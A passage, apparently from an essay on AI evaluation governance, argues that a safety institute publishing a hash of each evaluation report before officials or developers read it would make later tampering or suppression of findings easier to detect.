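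Publishing a hash doesn't show that the report is right. If AISI had published a hash of its Zero Energy results before it noticed the faulty router, the hash would have matched the mistaken results. A hash also doesn't ensure that the report will be published. But if the institute published the hash before the developer or any minister had read the draft, interference would be harder to hide. An official who wanted to soften the finding would have to explain why the published version didn't match the hash, or order the institute to withhold the report. A reporter or a congressional committee could then ask for report number 37, dated March 10, without knowing anything else about it.
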